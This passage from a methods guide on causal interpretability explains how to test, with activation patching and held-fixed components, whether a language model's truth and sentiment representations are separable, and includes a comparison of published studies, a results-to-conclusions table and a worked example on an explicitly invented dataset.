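| Back to its original value | Back to its original value | Truth and sentiment share a component |
| Still changed | Still changed | Truth affects the answer by another route |

Both answers are necessary because restoring sentiment also removes the side effect when the two concepts share a component. Only the truth answer then shows that the concepts could not be changed independently.

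If the truth and sentiment directions are not at right angles, exchanging the truth component directly changes the sentiment component at the patched layer. Holding the sentiment component fixed afterwards would then give the same result as if later layers computed sentiment from truth. The researcher should therefore also restore the sentiment value at the patched layer alone. If the side effect returns in later layers, those layers are computing it from truth.

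Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related method, path patching, in which a patch reaches only one chosen later component. They use it to tell whether component A affects the output through component B, or affects it directly while B amplifies or cancels A's signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

Holding a component fixed is a second intervention, with the usual risks. It may create a combination of activations that the model never produces on its own, and the recorded component may not contain all the sentiment information. Backup components may also compensate for the fixed one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research in which backup components replaced about 70% of a disabled component's contribution.

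### Which steps have published studies taken?

No study in the table follows the whole protocol. The last column concerns only the measurement of off-target effects.

| Study | Crossed concepts | Separate test data | Tested in both directions | Readout for side effects | Several strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (RAVEL) | No | Yes | Yes | The model's answers | No, natural source values |
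| Canby and colleagues | For the scoring probes | Yes | No | Probes | Yes |
| Arora and colleagues (CausalGym) | One feature varied at a time | Yes | No | None | No |
| Mueller and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probes | No, five times the maximum |

All four check whether the target changed. Their scores help compare methods or features, but none tests side effects against a margin or holds the second concept fixed in later layers. Sadeghi and Becker used matched random controls but did not measure off-target concepts.

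### From results to conclusions

The researcher works down this table and stops at the first row that fits.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The exchanged concept changes by less than the preset minimum, a side effect's interval crosses the edge of the margin, or the relabelled task works about as well as the real one | Uninformative |
| A side effect exceeds the margin, but random directions or the third concept give similar effects, or it disappears at natural doses; or clamping later neurons to their natural ranges removes the on-target effect or the side effect | Probable artifact |
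| Each exchange changes the other concept, or the patch copies tone from sources with the same truth value; holding sentiment fixed also restores truth | Entangled |
| Exchanging truth changes sentiment but not the reverse; the patch copies no tone; holding sentiment fixed removes the side effect and leaves truth changed | One-way dependence |
| Every side effect lies within the margin, in both directions and in every group | Separable within the tested range |

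Some results will not fit any row of the table. For example, if exchanging either concept also changes the other, and holding either one fixed does not prevent the change in the other, the model may compute each concept partly from the other at different layers.

### An invented dataset

Suppose the researcher tests four versions of each of 100 facts that they did not use to find the directions. Without intervention, the truth log-odds average +3 for true statements and −3 for false ones, a gap of 6. The sentiment log-odds average +2.6 for warm true statements, +1.4 for warm false ones and −2 for both kinds of cold statement. The average gap between warm and cold statements is therefore 4.

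Before the experiment, the researcher set the margins at 10% of these gaps, 0.6 for truth and 0.4 for sentiment. The smallest acceptable on-target effects are 80% of the gaps, 4.8 and 3.2. The exchanges gave these results:

| Exchange | Readout | Average change | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, right to wrong, source with the same tone | Truth | −5.4 | −5.6 to −5.2 |
| | Sentiment, warm statements | −1.1 | −1.3 to −0.9 |
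| | Sentiment, cold statements | −0.1 | −0.2 to 0.0 |
| Truth, source with the same truth but a different tone | Sentiment, warm statements | −0.1 | −0.2 to 0.0 |
| Sentiment, warm to cold, source with the same truth | Sentiment | −3.6 | −3.8 to −3.4 |
| | Truth | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.1 |

The test is informative because both concepts changed by 90% of their natural gaps, no interval crosses the edge of its margin, and DAS, which found the directions, changed the log-odds by only 0.6 on the relabelled task.

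The side effect of −1.1 on warm statements is well outside the margin and is unlikely to be an artifact. Nineteen random steps of the same length changed sentiment by at most 0.2, and tense barely changed. Half an exchange changed truth by −2.7 and warm sentiment by −0.55, which is the same ratio as for a full exchange. Clamping made little difference. The side effect is also close to the natural difference of 1.2 between warm truths and warm falsehoods.

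The patch did not copy sentiment from sources with the same truth value, and exchanging sentiment kept the change in truth within its margin. When the researcher held sentiment fixed in later layers, the change in the sentiment of warm statements shrank from −1.1 to −0.1, while truth still changed by −5.3. That change in sentiment shrank much less when they restored sentiment at the patched layer alone. The dependence therefore runs one way, with the model partly computing the sentiment of warm statements from their truth.

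If the researcher had tested only cold statements, they would have found a side effect of −0.1 and called the concepts separable. If the random steps had lowered warm sentiment by about 1, the side effect would probably have been an artifact. If the cold statement about Egypt had made warm statements much more negative, and holding sentiment fixed had also restored truth, the concepts would have been entangled. If truth had changed by only −1.5, the test would have been uninformative, however small the side effects were.

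The number of facts also matters. With 10 facts instead of 100 and the same spread, the interval for cold statements would run from about −0.45 to 0.25. Its lower end would fall outside the margin of 0.4, so an average side effect of −0.1 would no longer count as evidence that truth leaves the sentiment of cold statements unchanged.
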